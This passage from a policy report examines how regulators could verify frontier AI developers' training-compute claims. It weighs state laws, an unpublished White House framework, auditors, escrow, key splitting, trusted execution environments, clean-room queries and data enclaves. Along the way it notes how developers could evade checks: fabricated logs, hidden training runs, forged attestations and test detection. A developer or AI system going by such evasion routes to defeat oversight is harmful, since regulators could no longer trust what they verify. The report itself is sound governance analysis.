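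The RAISE Act could reach training records through the disclosure statement that every large frontier developer must file and renew at least every two years. The Act lists ordinary items, such as owners, addresses and contacts, but the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office". The office might therefore ask for a compute total or a description of the training data, and the Act penalises false answers. The Act's exemption for incident reports and risk assessments does not mention disclosure statements, so a developer might have to rely on New York's general public records exemption to keep its statement confidential. That exemption protects trade secrets, and it protects other business information if release would cause substantial competitive injury. The injury test is much like the one the Supreme Court rejected for federal records.

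The developer in the running example would fall outside both state laws because its model used about a thirteenth of the 10^26 operations needed for them to apply, and neither law requires it to file the log that would prove this.

### A federal framework with unpublished terms

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework under which the government could examine advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the framework in August but decided not to publish it. In *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Axios expected it to include confidentiality rules. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

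An official told The Next Web that the framework was unclassified but that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone. The tests of models' hacking abilities and the threshold for coverage are classified, and officials share the threshold with developers "as appropriate". Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration reviewed the text with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* described a worry that other companies would stay out because they did not know the terms. The published accounts describe access to models and do not mention training logs.

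On 7 August the advocacy group Protect Democracy asked four federal agencies for the framework's text, participants, legal authority and terms of participation. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the framework has no basis in legislation and that the administration could use it to favour some companies over others.

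Protect Democracy (2026) stated in its motion for an injunction, filed with the lawsuit, that the agencies had not substantively responded to its requests. FOIA has an exemption for classified information, which could cover the threshold, and one for internal deliberations, which could cover drafts. But courts do not normally let agencies use the deliberations exemption to withhold a policy they have adopted and are applying. Exemption 4 could protect what companies submitted, but it is very unlikely to protect a text that officials wrote.

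The Trade Secrets Act still protects a developer that files records under this framework. The developer can also rely on Exemption 4, because the Justice Department accepts assurances given directly to a company, even if they are not public. Its claim to compensation is much weaker. The guarantee in *Monsanto* was in a statute that anyone could read and only Congress could change, whereas the White House can presumably rewrite the framework at any time. If Protect Democracy is right about the framework's legal basis, a court might also doubt that the officials who wrote it had the power to promise secrecy.

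Because the terms are unpublished, it is also unclear who else will see what a developer provides. Axios could not establish which "trusted partners" would get early access to models, or whether they might include foreign governments. Before filing a training log, a developer would be wise to get a written promise, from an official authorized to make it, that names who may read the log and the purposes they may use it for.

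A statutory promise can also expire. According to Protect Democracy's injunction motion, a related federal programme called GOLD EAGLE depended on statutory protections that were due to expire on 30 September 2026. If those protections include secrecy, the reasoning in *Monsanto* suggests that filers could still claim compensation over records submitted before the protections expired, but not over those submitted later.

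### Leaving the defence of a secret to the agency

An agency may oppose a request for a company's records and later drop its opposition. After losing at trial in the food-stamp case, the Department of Agriculture decided not to appeal. It told the retailers of its decision, and their trade association took the case to the Supreme Court. A developer has to trust the agency holding its log to give a similar warning, and must be ready to pay for the lawsuit on its own.

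A developer that files training records also has to trust the agency not to release them by mistake. The Food and Drug Administration once posted details of a drug maker's manufacturing process on its website, where competitors could read them for months. A federal appeals court later allowed the company's claim for damages to proceed in *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005).

Federal agencies have no general duty to delete a company's records once they have finished with them, like the one Article 78 imposes in Europe. Federal records law requires them to keep many of those records for set periods. During that time, the developer must trust officials to decide which other agencies may see the log. That decision could matter a good deal to a company in conflict with one of those agencies, as Anthropic is with the Pentagon. If an official leaks the log, the same government decides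 whether to prosecute.

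## Leaving records with an accredited auditor or escrow agent

A developer that does not want its training log in government files can show it to a private firm instead. The regulator receives a conclusion, such as "this model used less than 10^25 FLOP", but not the records behind it. In the United States this also protects the log from FOIA requests, because the Supreme Court held in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) that a private body's data are not agency records unless an agency has obtained them. The firm can also hire specialists at salaries that few public agencies could match.

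A developer can leave its training records with an auditor, who reads them and signs an opinion about them, or with an escrow agent, who stores them unread and hands them over if an agreed event occurs. An audit is useful for questions that regulators already have, and escrow preserves the evidence in case new ones come up later.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The promise is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits.

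### An audit of the running example

The developer and the auditor first have to agree on the claim to be checked. "Less than 10^25 FLOP" is too loose, since the total depends on what counts as training. Their contract would identify the model by the hash of its final parameters, adopt the European Commission's counting rules, and cover every cluster of chips the developer owned or rented during the period. An auditor confined to one cluster could not see training steps run on another.

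The auditor could work at the developer's offices, on a computer the developer supplies, and take away no copy of the log. The auditor needs the model's configuration file, the token count in each record, the software logs that show which job used which chips, and the bills for electricity and rented hardware. The auditor does not need the training text or the source labels, so the developer can keep the data mix confidential unless the claim is about data.

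Adding up the token counts in the 2^20 records gives 13 trillion, and 6ND gives 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. This only checks the developer's arithmetic on its own records, so the auditor also needs the hardware logs. Suppose the run used 8,192 chips, each achieving 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP a day in total. The run should then have taken between 27 and 28 days. If the logs show that the developer had the chips for 40 days, the auditor has to find out what the chips did for the other 12, because eight more days of training would have taken the model over the threshold. The developer may answer that the chips were running exploratory research, which does not count. The auditor would then read the code for those jobs and interview the staff who ran them.

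In the signed opinion, the auditor might say that the records support the claim and that it found no unexplained use of the listed clusters. The opinion would omit N, D, the data mix and even the exact compute total. It should also list what the auditor did not see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that each report list its exclusions and the reasons for them, and that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. It recommends giving the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and giving the public a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. A developer that wants to keep N and D from the government would have to make sure the regulator's version omits them.

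### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far a reader can rely on an audit. The levels cover safety and security in general, but each also implies a certain amount of access to training records.

| Level | Access to training records | What the auditor still assumes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company's statements about training | The statements are true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
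| AAL-2 | Samples of logs, records of how the company allocated computation, part of the data | The samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Detailed logs with cryptographic provenance, all the data, continuous monitoring | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs on all infrastructure, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

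They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Neither level would settle the claim in the running example if the regulator suspected fraud. An auditor at AAL-2 could do the recalculation above but could not rule out an undisclosed run. Their example of a conclusion at AAL-3 is that there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed size, which is the finding a regulator would most want. In January 2026 they called AAL-3 very difficult at best, and thought it might be ready by early 2027 if significant investment began soon.

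Brundage also runs AVERI, an institute that promotes these audits. Its funders include the insurance business AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

A third party could get better evidence by watching the training as it happens. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype platform that trains the model itself. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings, and the platform runs the job, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a record of them. Developers can't run their own code on the platform, which prevents them from falsifying the record from inside but greatly limits what they can do. The prototype handles only simple classification and regression tasks in one software framework, and a frontier developer would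 have to hand its data and model to whoever operated the machines.

### Who may call themselves an auditor

California has gone furthest towards a public scheme. CIO Dive reported in September 2026 that Governor Newsom had signed SB 813, which deals with how outside organisations verify compliance with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Only registered auditors may offer or conduct AI audits, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the legislation. According to a CalMatters summary written before the signing, AB 1405 bans auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, and allows the state to remove violators from the registry.

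Registration is weaker than accreditation, which would test whether an auditor is competent. According to a California Assembly analysis, the 2025 version of AB 1405 neither required audits nor prescribed how to do them, although it set minimum standards of confidentiality and conduct. SB 813 leaves the standards for verifiers to working groups. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. Illinois has made annual audits compulsory before there is any settled test of who is fit to do them.

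Congress is also considering an audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, objects that oversight begins too late without contemporaneous records and truly independent verification. Contemporaneous records bear directly on training claims because an auditor who arrives after the run can only read what the developer chose to record.

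### Depositing the log in escrow

Software vendors have long used escrow to protect customers who depend on a licensed program. The vendor deposits the source code, the version that programmers can read and change, with an agent, who releases it to the customer if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program.

The developer in the running example could encrypt each day's records and send them to an agent, along with a hash that it also gives to the regulator. Storage would be cheap. A million records of 10 kilobytes each take up about 10 gigabytes, and even the training text, at four bytes per token, would take up about 52 terabytes. Daily deposits also make fraud harder, because the developer would have to decide each day which steps it might later want to hide.

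A deposit that nobody has read may be worthless. Software customers have opened deposits and found old versions or missing files, so escrow agents offer to compile the code and compare the result with the program in use. The full equivalent for a training log would be to repeat the training, which would take as much computation as the original run. A test that takes less computation is for a technician to decrypt the deposit on an isolated machine and run a short program. The program checks that the records run from 1 to 1,048,576 without a gap, that their hashes match the ones the regulator holds, and that the token counts produce the claimed total. The technician reports only a pass or a fail and then wipes the machine. A deposit that passes is readable and consistent, but its records could still be fabricated, so the test works best alongside an audit of the hardware logs.

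The contract has to specify when the agent releases the file. Reasonable conditions would be a court order, the developer's consent, its insolvency, or its failure to produce its own copy after a lawful request. The agent would notify the developer, which might have ten working days to object before an arbitrator decides. The conditions should be specific, because otherwise an agent afraid of a lawsuit will wait for a judge. The contract should also set a date for destroying the deposit. In Europe, that date would need to allow for the ten years or more in which the Commission can still impose a fine.

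Escrow agents commonly cap their liability at a sum tied to their fees, which would be far less than the value of a frontier developer's data mix. Encryption makes this cap easier to accept, since a stolen copy is useless without the key. However, a developer with the only key could deliberately lose it to keep the records from being read. Giving the only key to the regulator instead would let it read the records just by ordering the agent to release them.

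### Splitting the key among five holders

In 1979, Adi Shamir published a solution now called threshold secret sharing. It works because three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. The developer picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the key and gives each holder one point on it. Any three holders can reconstruct the parabola and read off the key.

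In a toy version, the key is 42 and the curve is the remainder when 42 + 7x + 3x² is divided by 97.

| Holder | x | 42 + 7x + 3x² | Share (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 1 | 52 | 52 |
| Auditor | 2 | 68 | 68 |
| Developer | 3 | 90 | 90 |
| Court | 4 | 118 | 21 |
| Notary | 5 | 152 | 55 |

The regulator, auditor and developer can recover the key as 3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 90 = 42. Without the developer, the regulator and auditor know only that the key is the developer's share minus 48. That share could be any number from 0 to 96, and so could the key, so they learn nothing about the key from their own two shares. A real scheme works the same way, but uses a 256-bit key and replaces 97 with a prime number of about 78 digits.

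Ten different trios can open the file, and so can any larger group. Six of the trios include the developer. The other four are:

- regulator, auditor and court
- regulator, auditor and notary
- regulator, court and notary
- auditor, court and notary

The developer therefore can't block access by refusing to cooperate, and the regulator needs at least two other holders to open the file. The file can still be opened if two holders lose their shares. If the parties want to require the court's consent every time, the developer can split the key into two pieces that are both needed. It gives one piece to the court and divides the other among the remaining four holders so that any two of them can recover it.

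The mathematics does not make the holders independent of one another. If the regulator, court and notary are all in the same country, a government that can compel all three can open the file, so a developer worried about that government would want the notary abroad. Any three holders can also prevent the file from being opened, and an auditor who depends on the developer's fees might be one of the three.

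### The developer pays and chooses

An auditor who finds a problem may lose the client. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy there in a two-year trial with 473 plants. For a random half of the plants, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, sent a second team to recheck some readings, and later tied pay to accuracy. Auditors in the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Those in the new system were 80% less likely to do so, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

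The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which mattered most. AI regulators could copy most of the package by charging developers a levy and assigning auditors themselves. Brundage and colleagues list levies, regulator-run pools and payment by insurers as options but do not choose between them, although they want auditors at AAL-3 to be paid by someone other than the company they audit. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules.

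Rechecking would be less effective for training records than it was for pollution in Gujarat, where a second inspector could take a fresh sample from the same chimney. Once a training run has finished, a second auditor gets the same records from the same developer, so the recheck would expose a careless or dishonest auditor but probably not a missing record.

### Rivals as clients, and one more copy to steal

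The few people qualified to audit one frontier developer will probably audit its rivals as well. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. They see a benefit in auditors spreading good practice from one company to another, but a developer with an unusually good data mix may see this as a risk. Contracts can require waiting periods before an auditor joins a client or a client's employee becomes an auditor. They can also divide the work so that whoever counts the tokens never sees the source labels, though the lead auditor would still need both N and D to calculate the total.

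Each extra holder of the records is another target for thieves. The auditor can avoid most of this risk by reading the log on the developer's premises, but still needs working papers to show how they reached their opinion, and another auditor should be able to repeat the key steps from those papers. In the running example, the papers would contain N and D. The auditor could encrypt them and put them in the same escrow as the log, where the developer could not quietly change them either.

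### When the overseer leaked to the auditor

Bodies that supervise auditors also hold secrets, and the best-known leak of these was from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the work of American financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. In 2013 the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected, and the firm was under pressure to improve. The SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2018) alleges that a PCAOB employee who joined KPMG in 2015 brought the confidential list of audits due for inspection that year. In March 2016 another PCAOB employee, who had been passed over for promotion, phoned a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 12 clients on the new list. The same employee also leaked the 2017 lists while looking for a job at KPMG.

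The two earlier leaks had different effects. By the time the 2015 list arrived, KPMG had locked the working papers for all but two of the audits, and the SEC found no sign that anyone changed them. The 2016 list arrived within the 45 days KPMG allowed for assembling its final files, and staff reviewed the papers for seven banks again and proposed edits before the inspectors came. A developer or auditor that had committed to its records beforehand would have gained much less from knowing which ones an inspector planned to open.

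PCAOB rules had forbidden all these disclosures, even by former employees. KPMG admitted the SEC's allegations and paid $50 million, according to Reuters' *KPMG to pay $50M for using stolen data, exam fraud*. Courts convicted six people of federal crimes but later threw out all the convictions, as Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024) recounts. Prosecutors had concluded from recent rulings that the inspection plans were not property under the fraud law, because they were valuable only for regulating. A stolen data mix would probably count as property because it has commercial value to its owner, but an inspector's list of training records to check might not.

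### Whom the developer and the regulator now have to trust

With a third party, the developer relies mainly on a contract. It can choose the firm, decide which employees see the data mix, and sue if one of them discloses it, which is more control than it has over officials. However, auditors usually have far less money than the companies they audit, so a successful lawsuit might recover little. The state may also be able to obtain the records from a private auditor. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the Supreme Court let the tax authority obtain an accounting firm's working papers about a client.

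The regulator has to trust the auditor's skill and independence, and the body that accredits the auditor. A regulator that doubts the auditor's opinion will want to see the log, and the European Commission could use Article 91 to demand it from the developer, regardless of the developer's contract with the auditor.

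## Letting the regulator query records that stay with the developer

A regulator that doubts an auditor's opinion could query the training log itself without taking a copy. In a code-to-data clean room, the regulator writes a short program, the developer runs it on the records where they are stored, and the regulator receives only a checked answer. The regulator chooses the question, which it can't do when it relies on an auditor's certificate, and it can send a new query if the threshold changes. The government holds no copy of the log that an official could leak or a competitor could request.

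### Five things to protect

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of such arrangements. Under structured transparency, the parties decide who may know what, when, and what they may do with it, then build a system that enforces those rules.

They trace the difficulty to two features of information. First, anyone who receives a copy can misuse it, and the owner can only hope that the law deters them. Second, a single fact is hard to verify apart from the record that contains it. A doorman who needs to know only whether a customer is old enough sees the whole driving licence, because a birth date cut out of the card would prove nothing. A compute total taken out of a training log would also prove nothing on its own. An overseer could read the whole log and vouch for the total, but someone would then have to supervise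 the overseer.

Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts, which apply to the running example as follows.

| Part | What it means for the training log |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | The regulator gets its answer without seeing the records |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the answer to N, D or the data mix |
| Input verification | The regulator can confirm that the query ran on the genuine, complete log |
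| Output verification | Both sides can confirm that the answer came from the agreed program |
| Flow governance | Neither side can change the rules alone |

A yes-or-no answer protects output privacy well. Input privacy and input verification are harder to combine, because the obvious way to check that records are genuine is to read them.

### One query from start to finish

Suppose the regulator wants to know whether the model in the running example used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer first supplies a mock log, with invented records in the same format as the real ones. The regulator's programmer uses it to find the right field and write the query:

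```
total = sum of the FLOP field over all records
if total > 10^25, answer "yes"; otherwise answer "no"
```

The programmer should test the query on two mock logs, one above the threshold and one below it, with numbers of a realistic size, because small numbers would not expose an error in how the total is stored. Each real record holds about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP. That just fits in a 64-bit integer, a common format for whole numbers, whose largest value is about 9.2 × 10^18. The sum of two records does not fit. Some data tools give no error when this happens and continue with a wrong total that is still below the threshold, so the query would return "no" for every model.

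Before running the code on the real log, the developer checks it for anything that would return more than one word, save a file or connect to the internet, and can ask for changes. The program then adds up 1,048,576 values in a few seconds, gets 7.8 × 10^24 and returns "no". Before releasing the answer, the developer compares it with earlier answers, because a series of questions with different thresholds could reveal the exact total.

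A careful regulator would also have the program look for missing steps, as in the escrow test, and check that the FLOP in each record equals 6N times its token count. The program reads N from the configuration file, but the regulator receives only a pass or a fail.

### Confirming which program ran

So far, the regulator has only the developer's word that anyone ran the query. An employee could have typed the answer "no" without running it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) offers better evidence. It is a protected part of a computer in which the processor encrypts the memory, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change its contents. The processor can also issue an attestation, which is a signed statement identifying the program running in the TEE.

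*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains why the signature should be trusted. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a signing key, and publishes a certificate authenticating that key. When the TEE starts, each layer of software hashes the next before running it, so the hashes cover the whole stack. The chip signs them together with a random number that the verifier has just chosen, which stops the developer from reusing an old attestation. The regulator and the developer can each build the software from its public source code and compare its hashes with the signed ones. If they match, the developer encrypts the log so that only this TEE can open it, and sends it in.

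Adding up a million numbers takes little computation on any machine, so the added cost of a TEE matters only for heavier work, such as testing or training a model. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran safety benchmarks on a small Llama model in a TEE on Amazon's cloud, which signed the results for publication. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on a similar machine without the TEE and $0.12 on a graphics processor, which their TEE could not use. Newer hardware has removed most of this penalty. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), models can now run almost as fast with the protection as without it.

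Both sides still have to trust the chip maker, which controls the signing certificates and the closed low-level firmware. Other risks are physical tampering and side channels, where an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on TEEs, and their design lets users reject versions with known flaws. A developer that hosts the machine might use its physical access to extract a signing key and forge an answer, so the regulator might prefer a machine in a third party's building.

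Attestation also cannot show that the log is true. It shows which program ran on which file, but a developer could supply an invented file, even one it had committed to during training. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that current AI chips already count their operations, but that the counters are designed for debugging and are accessible through the firmware.

In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) propose running the training itself in a TEE as a partial remedy. Their system hashes each data record as the program reads it. Training usually reads data in random order, so the system uses a hash that gives the same result in any order. The TEE then signs a statement linking the dataset to the resulting model. The system adds less than 11% overhead to common operations. Its threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks. The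 statement covers only the work done inside the TEE, so the regulator would have to check that the model on sale has the same hash as the one in the statement.

### When the question is a secret too

A query about the compute total reveals little about what the regulator suspects, because the threshold is in the law. But suppose a whistleblower reports that the developer disguised eight days of training as research, and the regulator asks for the FLOP of all jobs labelled "research" on one cluster from 3 to 10 March. If the developer reviews this query, it learns what the regulator suspects and perhaps who the whistleblower is. Even if it can't alter the log, it can prepare an explanation or delete emails that would contradict its explanation.

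Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe this as one half of a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. They compare it with the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and weakened their emission controls at other times. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it would not need to detect it. The European Commission's power to have a provider's access logs switched off responds to the same worry.

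But the developer has a good reason to read the queries, because an unreviewed query might return the training data mix. Any method of hiding queries from the developer therefore weakens its review.

A neutral intermediary could read the regulator's query and tell the developer only that the query follows the agreed rules. The developer would have to rely on the judgement of someone who knows its data less well. Bucknall and colleagues expect this to be politically difficult, because owners would give up some control.

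The regulator could also hide its query among decoys. If the developer approves 50 queries and the regulator secretly runs one of them in a TEE, the developer learns only that one of the 50 reflects the regulator's suspicion. The developer can still review every query in full, but it has to review 50 times as many, and a query about eight particular days in March would probably stand out.

In another version, the developer approves a template, such as "add up the FLOP of jobs with this label between these dates", and the regulator fills in the blanks inside the TEE. The developer can review the query's logic but not the values the regulator enters. A regulator could single out one job by choosing a narrow enough date range, so the template would need to require a minimum number of jobs per query and limit repeated use.

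The software that Trask, Messing and colleagues describe lets a party black out parts of its code. A tool checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the TEE. This prevents a secret transfer, but the tool does not check what the official answer reveals. For example, a hidden query that returns "yes" might have tested whether N is above 90 billion. The developer would have to limit the length of the answer and accept not knowing what it means.

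Finally, homomorphic encryption would let the developer run a query that it cannot read at all. The developer's review could then do little more than limit the size of the answer. This method also takes heavy computation, even for simple tasks.

For compute claims, templates look like the best compromise, because there is a limited number of sensible questions to ask about a total. If the regulator keeps its queries secret, its programmer may also misunderstand a field that the developer could have explained. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who concluded after an outside audit that they could have helped the auditors more if they had known more about the auditors' methods. It would make sense for the regulator to ask routine questions openly and hide only those that follow up a suspicion of fraud.

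### Trials with platforms, developers and governments

The non-profit OpenMined develops PySyft, open-source software for remote queries of this kind. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial at the video platform Dailymotion. Researchers wrote code against mock data to test whether the platform's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion reviewed the code and ran it on its own records, and the researchers found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive videos.

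LinkedIn let researchers run similar queries on about 70 million rows of data on posts in users' feeds, according to OpenDP, a privacy software project. It required them to use differential privacy, which adds random noise to answers to protect individuals, and limited how much each researcher's answers could reveal in total.

The trial closest to the running example involved a language model's training data. In OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*, an evaluator searched more than 200,000 documents held by the research group EleutherAI for three biological agents, chosen as harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. EleutherAI inspected the roughly 60 documents the search found and released only a summary.

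| Search term | Share of relevant documents found | Share of results that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 60% | 11% |
| influenza | 57% | 21% |

The trial showed that the procedure works, but a search that misses two documents in five cannot establish that a developer left something out. Searching for an exact document would be more reliable, although Shen and colleagues warn that even this depends on how long and distinctive the text is. OpenMined left to future work how the evaluator could be confident that the query had run on the promised data.

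The UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tested a trusted execution environment (TEE) in 2024. The institute supplied biology questions and Anthropic supplied a model, and the TEE certified that it ran only code that both had approved. The evaluation took less than two hours. However, the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions were a five-row sample of a public dataset. Anthropic could also see the evaluation code.

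In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (27 August 2026), Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a trial that used real secrets. AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage runs, and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with their own unpublished prompts. Neither evaluator saw the model's parameters, and Google did not see the prompts.

This was a clear advance on 2024, but the evaluators still had to trust Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that verified the attestation. AVERI also accepted some proprietary Google code that it could not inspect. Trask and colleagues conclude in their technical report that legal agreements and code review now hold back such evaluations more than computing costs do. A query on a training log would avoid part of this difficulty, because a program that adds up a column is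 much easier to review than one that runs a frontier model.

### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain has much longer experience of inspecting a company's secrets on the company's premises. In 2010 the Chinese telecoms equipment maker Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury under an agreement with the government. Huawei owned the centre, but its roughly 40 staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved their work programme. The staff could examine Huawei's source code in far more depth than a yes-or-no query would allow.

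For years, according to Tom's Hardware's *UK Report*, the centre's Oversight Board could not verify that the source code under review was the code running in British networks. Huawei could have shown the reviewers a clean version and shipped another. The NCSC wanted repeatable builds, so that reviewers could build the program from the source code and compare it with the installed one.

By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight product builds in this way, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). The board complained that each match was still a "bespoke project" and not a normal result of Huawei's process. Four British operators were also using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, which multiplied the work. Huawei later promised to make matching possible for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020.

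A regulator querying a training log would face the same problem with the model on sale. It could repeat a few training steps from a saved checkpoint and compare the result with the next checkpoint, instead of repeating the whole run. The trusted execution environment (TEE) would then need the model's parameters and some of the training data as well as the log, which makes the developer's review harder.

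The centre also had to protect its independence. In 2019 it delayed telling Huawei the full details of a security flaw so that Britain could deal with the risk first. In 2020 a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of products to examine, and the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) says the NCSC must be free to make that choice. Auditors from Ernst & Young found the centre's independence sound that year, but they also found that Huawei had delivered hardware late for six of nine requests. An AI developer could similarly frustrate a regulator by taking months to review each query.

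### What each side still takes on trust

The developer has to trust the regulator to ask only what it needs to know, especially if some queries are hidden. It also has to trust the regulator with the answers, which become government records subject to the same secrecy and public records laws as any other filing. Officials can combine the answers with electricity figures or a competitor's data in ways that checks in the clean room can't prevent.

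The regulator has to trust the developer to record the run honestly, reveal every log relevant to the claim and keep the logs readable for years. The regulator has no copy if the developer deletes a log or goes bankrupt, so it would be sensible to also deposit a sealed copy with an escrow agent. In OpenMined's early trials, the owner could also refuse to answer any question, and Beers and Toner want legislation to compel answers to important ones. In Europe, a developer that refused a reasonable query might face a demand for the whole log under Article 91, which gives it a strong reason to cooperate.

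## Statistical data enclaves and the Five Safes as a model

An analyst who can browse a training log may notice a gap or an odd label that an analyst limited to queries might not think to look for. Statistical agencies have for decades let approved outsiders browse and analyse confidential business records in controlled settings called data enclaves, where staff check every result before it leaves. A regulator could read a training log on similar terms without taking a copy.

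### From application to released table

In the United States, the Census Bureau and partner institutions run the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs). A researcher first proposes a project, which must benefit the bureau's work if it uses the bureau's data. The researcher must then pass a background investigation, give fingerprints and take an oath of confidentiality, according to the Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*.

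According to the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers' *Researcher Handbook* (2026), researchers usually work in a secure room, at a terminal with no hard drive, email or internet access. The data stay on the bureau's servers. Researchers may not bring in a laptop or take out handwritten notes. They may not discuss unreleased results outside secure facilities, even with colleagues on the same project.

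To take a table out of the enclave, the researcher submits it with a memo and supporting statistics, such as the number of firms behind each figure. Officials check that the table falls within the approved project and does not expose anyone, then email it to the researcher. This typically takes at least six weeks. Researchers who only need to release whether an effect is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant can use a faster review.

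Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs a similar enclave, the Secure Research Service, which it says had 868 current projects in July 2026. Researchers need a suitable degree or three years of quantitative experience, and must pass a test on handling confidential data. ONS reports that in the year to September 2026, the median time to approve a project was 50 working days, and the median wait for data after approval was another 17. Researchers can use some datasets only in special rooms and others from an approved office or home, but none from outside the UK. ONS staff check all outputs, and researchers may not export machine learning models because these could contain memorised records.

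These delays would be a problem in an investigation. Access is also discretionary. The *Applicant User Guide* (2026) for the SAP Portal, the American application website, states that the federal education statistics agency has stopped accepting applications. A regulator using an enclave would need a legal right of entry and a deadline for checking its outputs, or whoever ran the enclave could delay the case.

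### Penalties and known breaches

The main American law on statistical secrecy is the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA). Under the U.S. Code's *Confidential Information Protection*, an official or sworn agent who wilfully discloses protected information faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. Researchers who have taken the Census Bureau's oath count as agents. The bureau's own secrecy law has the same maximum penalties and also covers people who have left the bureau. The Trade Secrets Act has lower maximum penalties and weaker coverage of people who have left their posts.

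In Britain, the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 punishes unlawful disclosure with up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. It protects information about identifiable companies as well as people.

Desai, Ritchie and Welpton (2016), in *Five Safes*, knew of no national statistical agency that had pursued a criminal case against a researcher for misusing data. They report that most known errors by academics were mistakes, and that most of the others came from people who ignored a rule because it was inconvenient. In their experience, researchers take the loss of data or funding more seriously than the threat of prosecution.

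The FSRDCs penalise researchers who release results without approval, even if officials would have approved the results. A first offence leads to a suspension and a warning letter, usually copied to the researcher's superior. A second leads to a one-year ban on applying for new projects, and a third to a lifetime ban.

This record is reassuring, but it comes from people who design and run enclaves, and it includes only the breaches that someone noticed. Academics also have little to gain from stealing a company's figures, whereas a regulator's analyst might be able to sell a data mix or use it in their next job.

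Enclaves are also better at protecting large files than short facts. Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) point out in *Not fit for Purpose* that a determined person can leave even the most secure room with whatever they can remember. They could remember only a tiny part of a national census, but perhaps both the parameter count and the token count in the running example.

### The Five Safes applied to a training log

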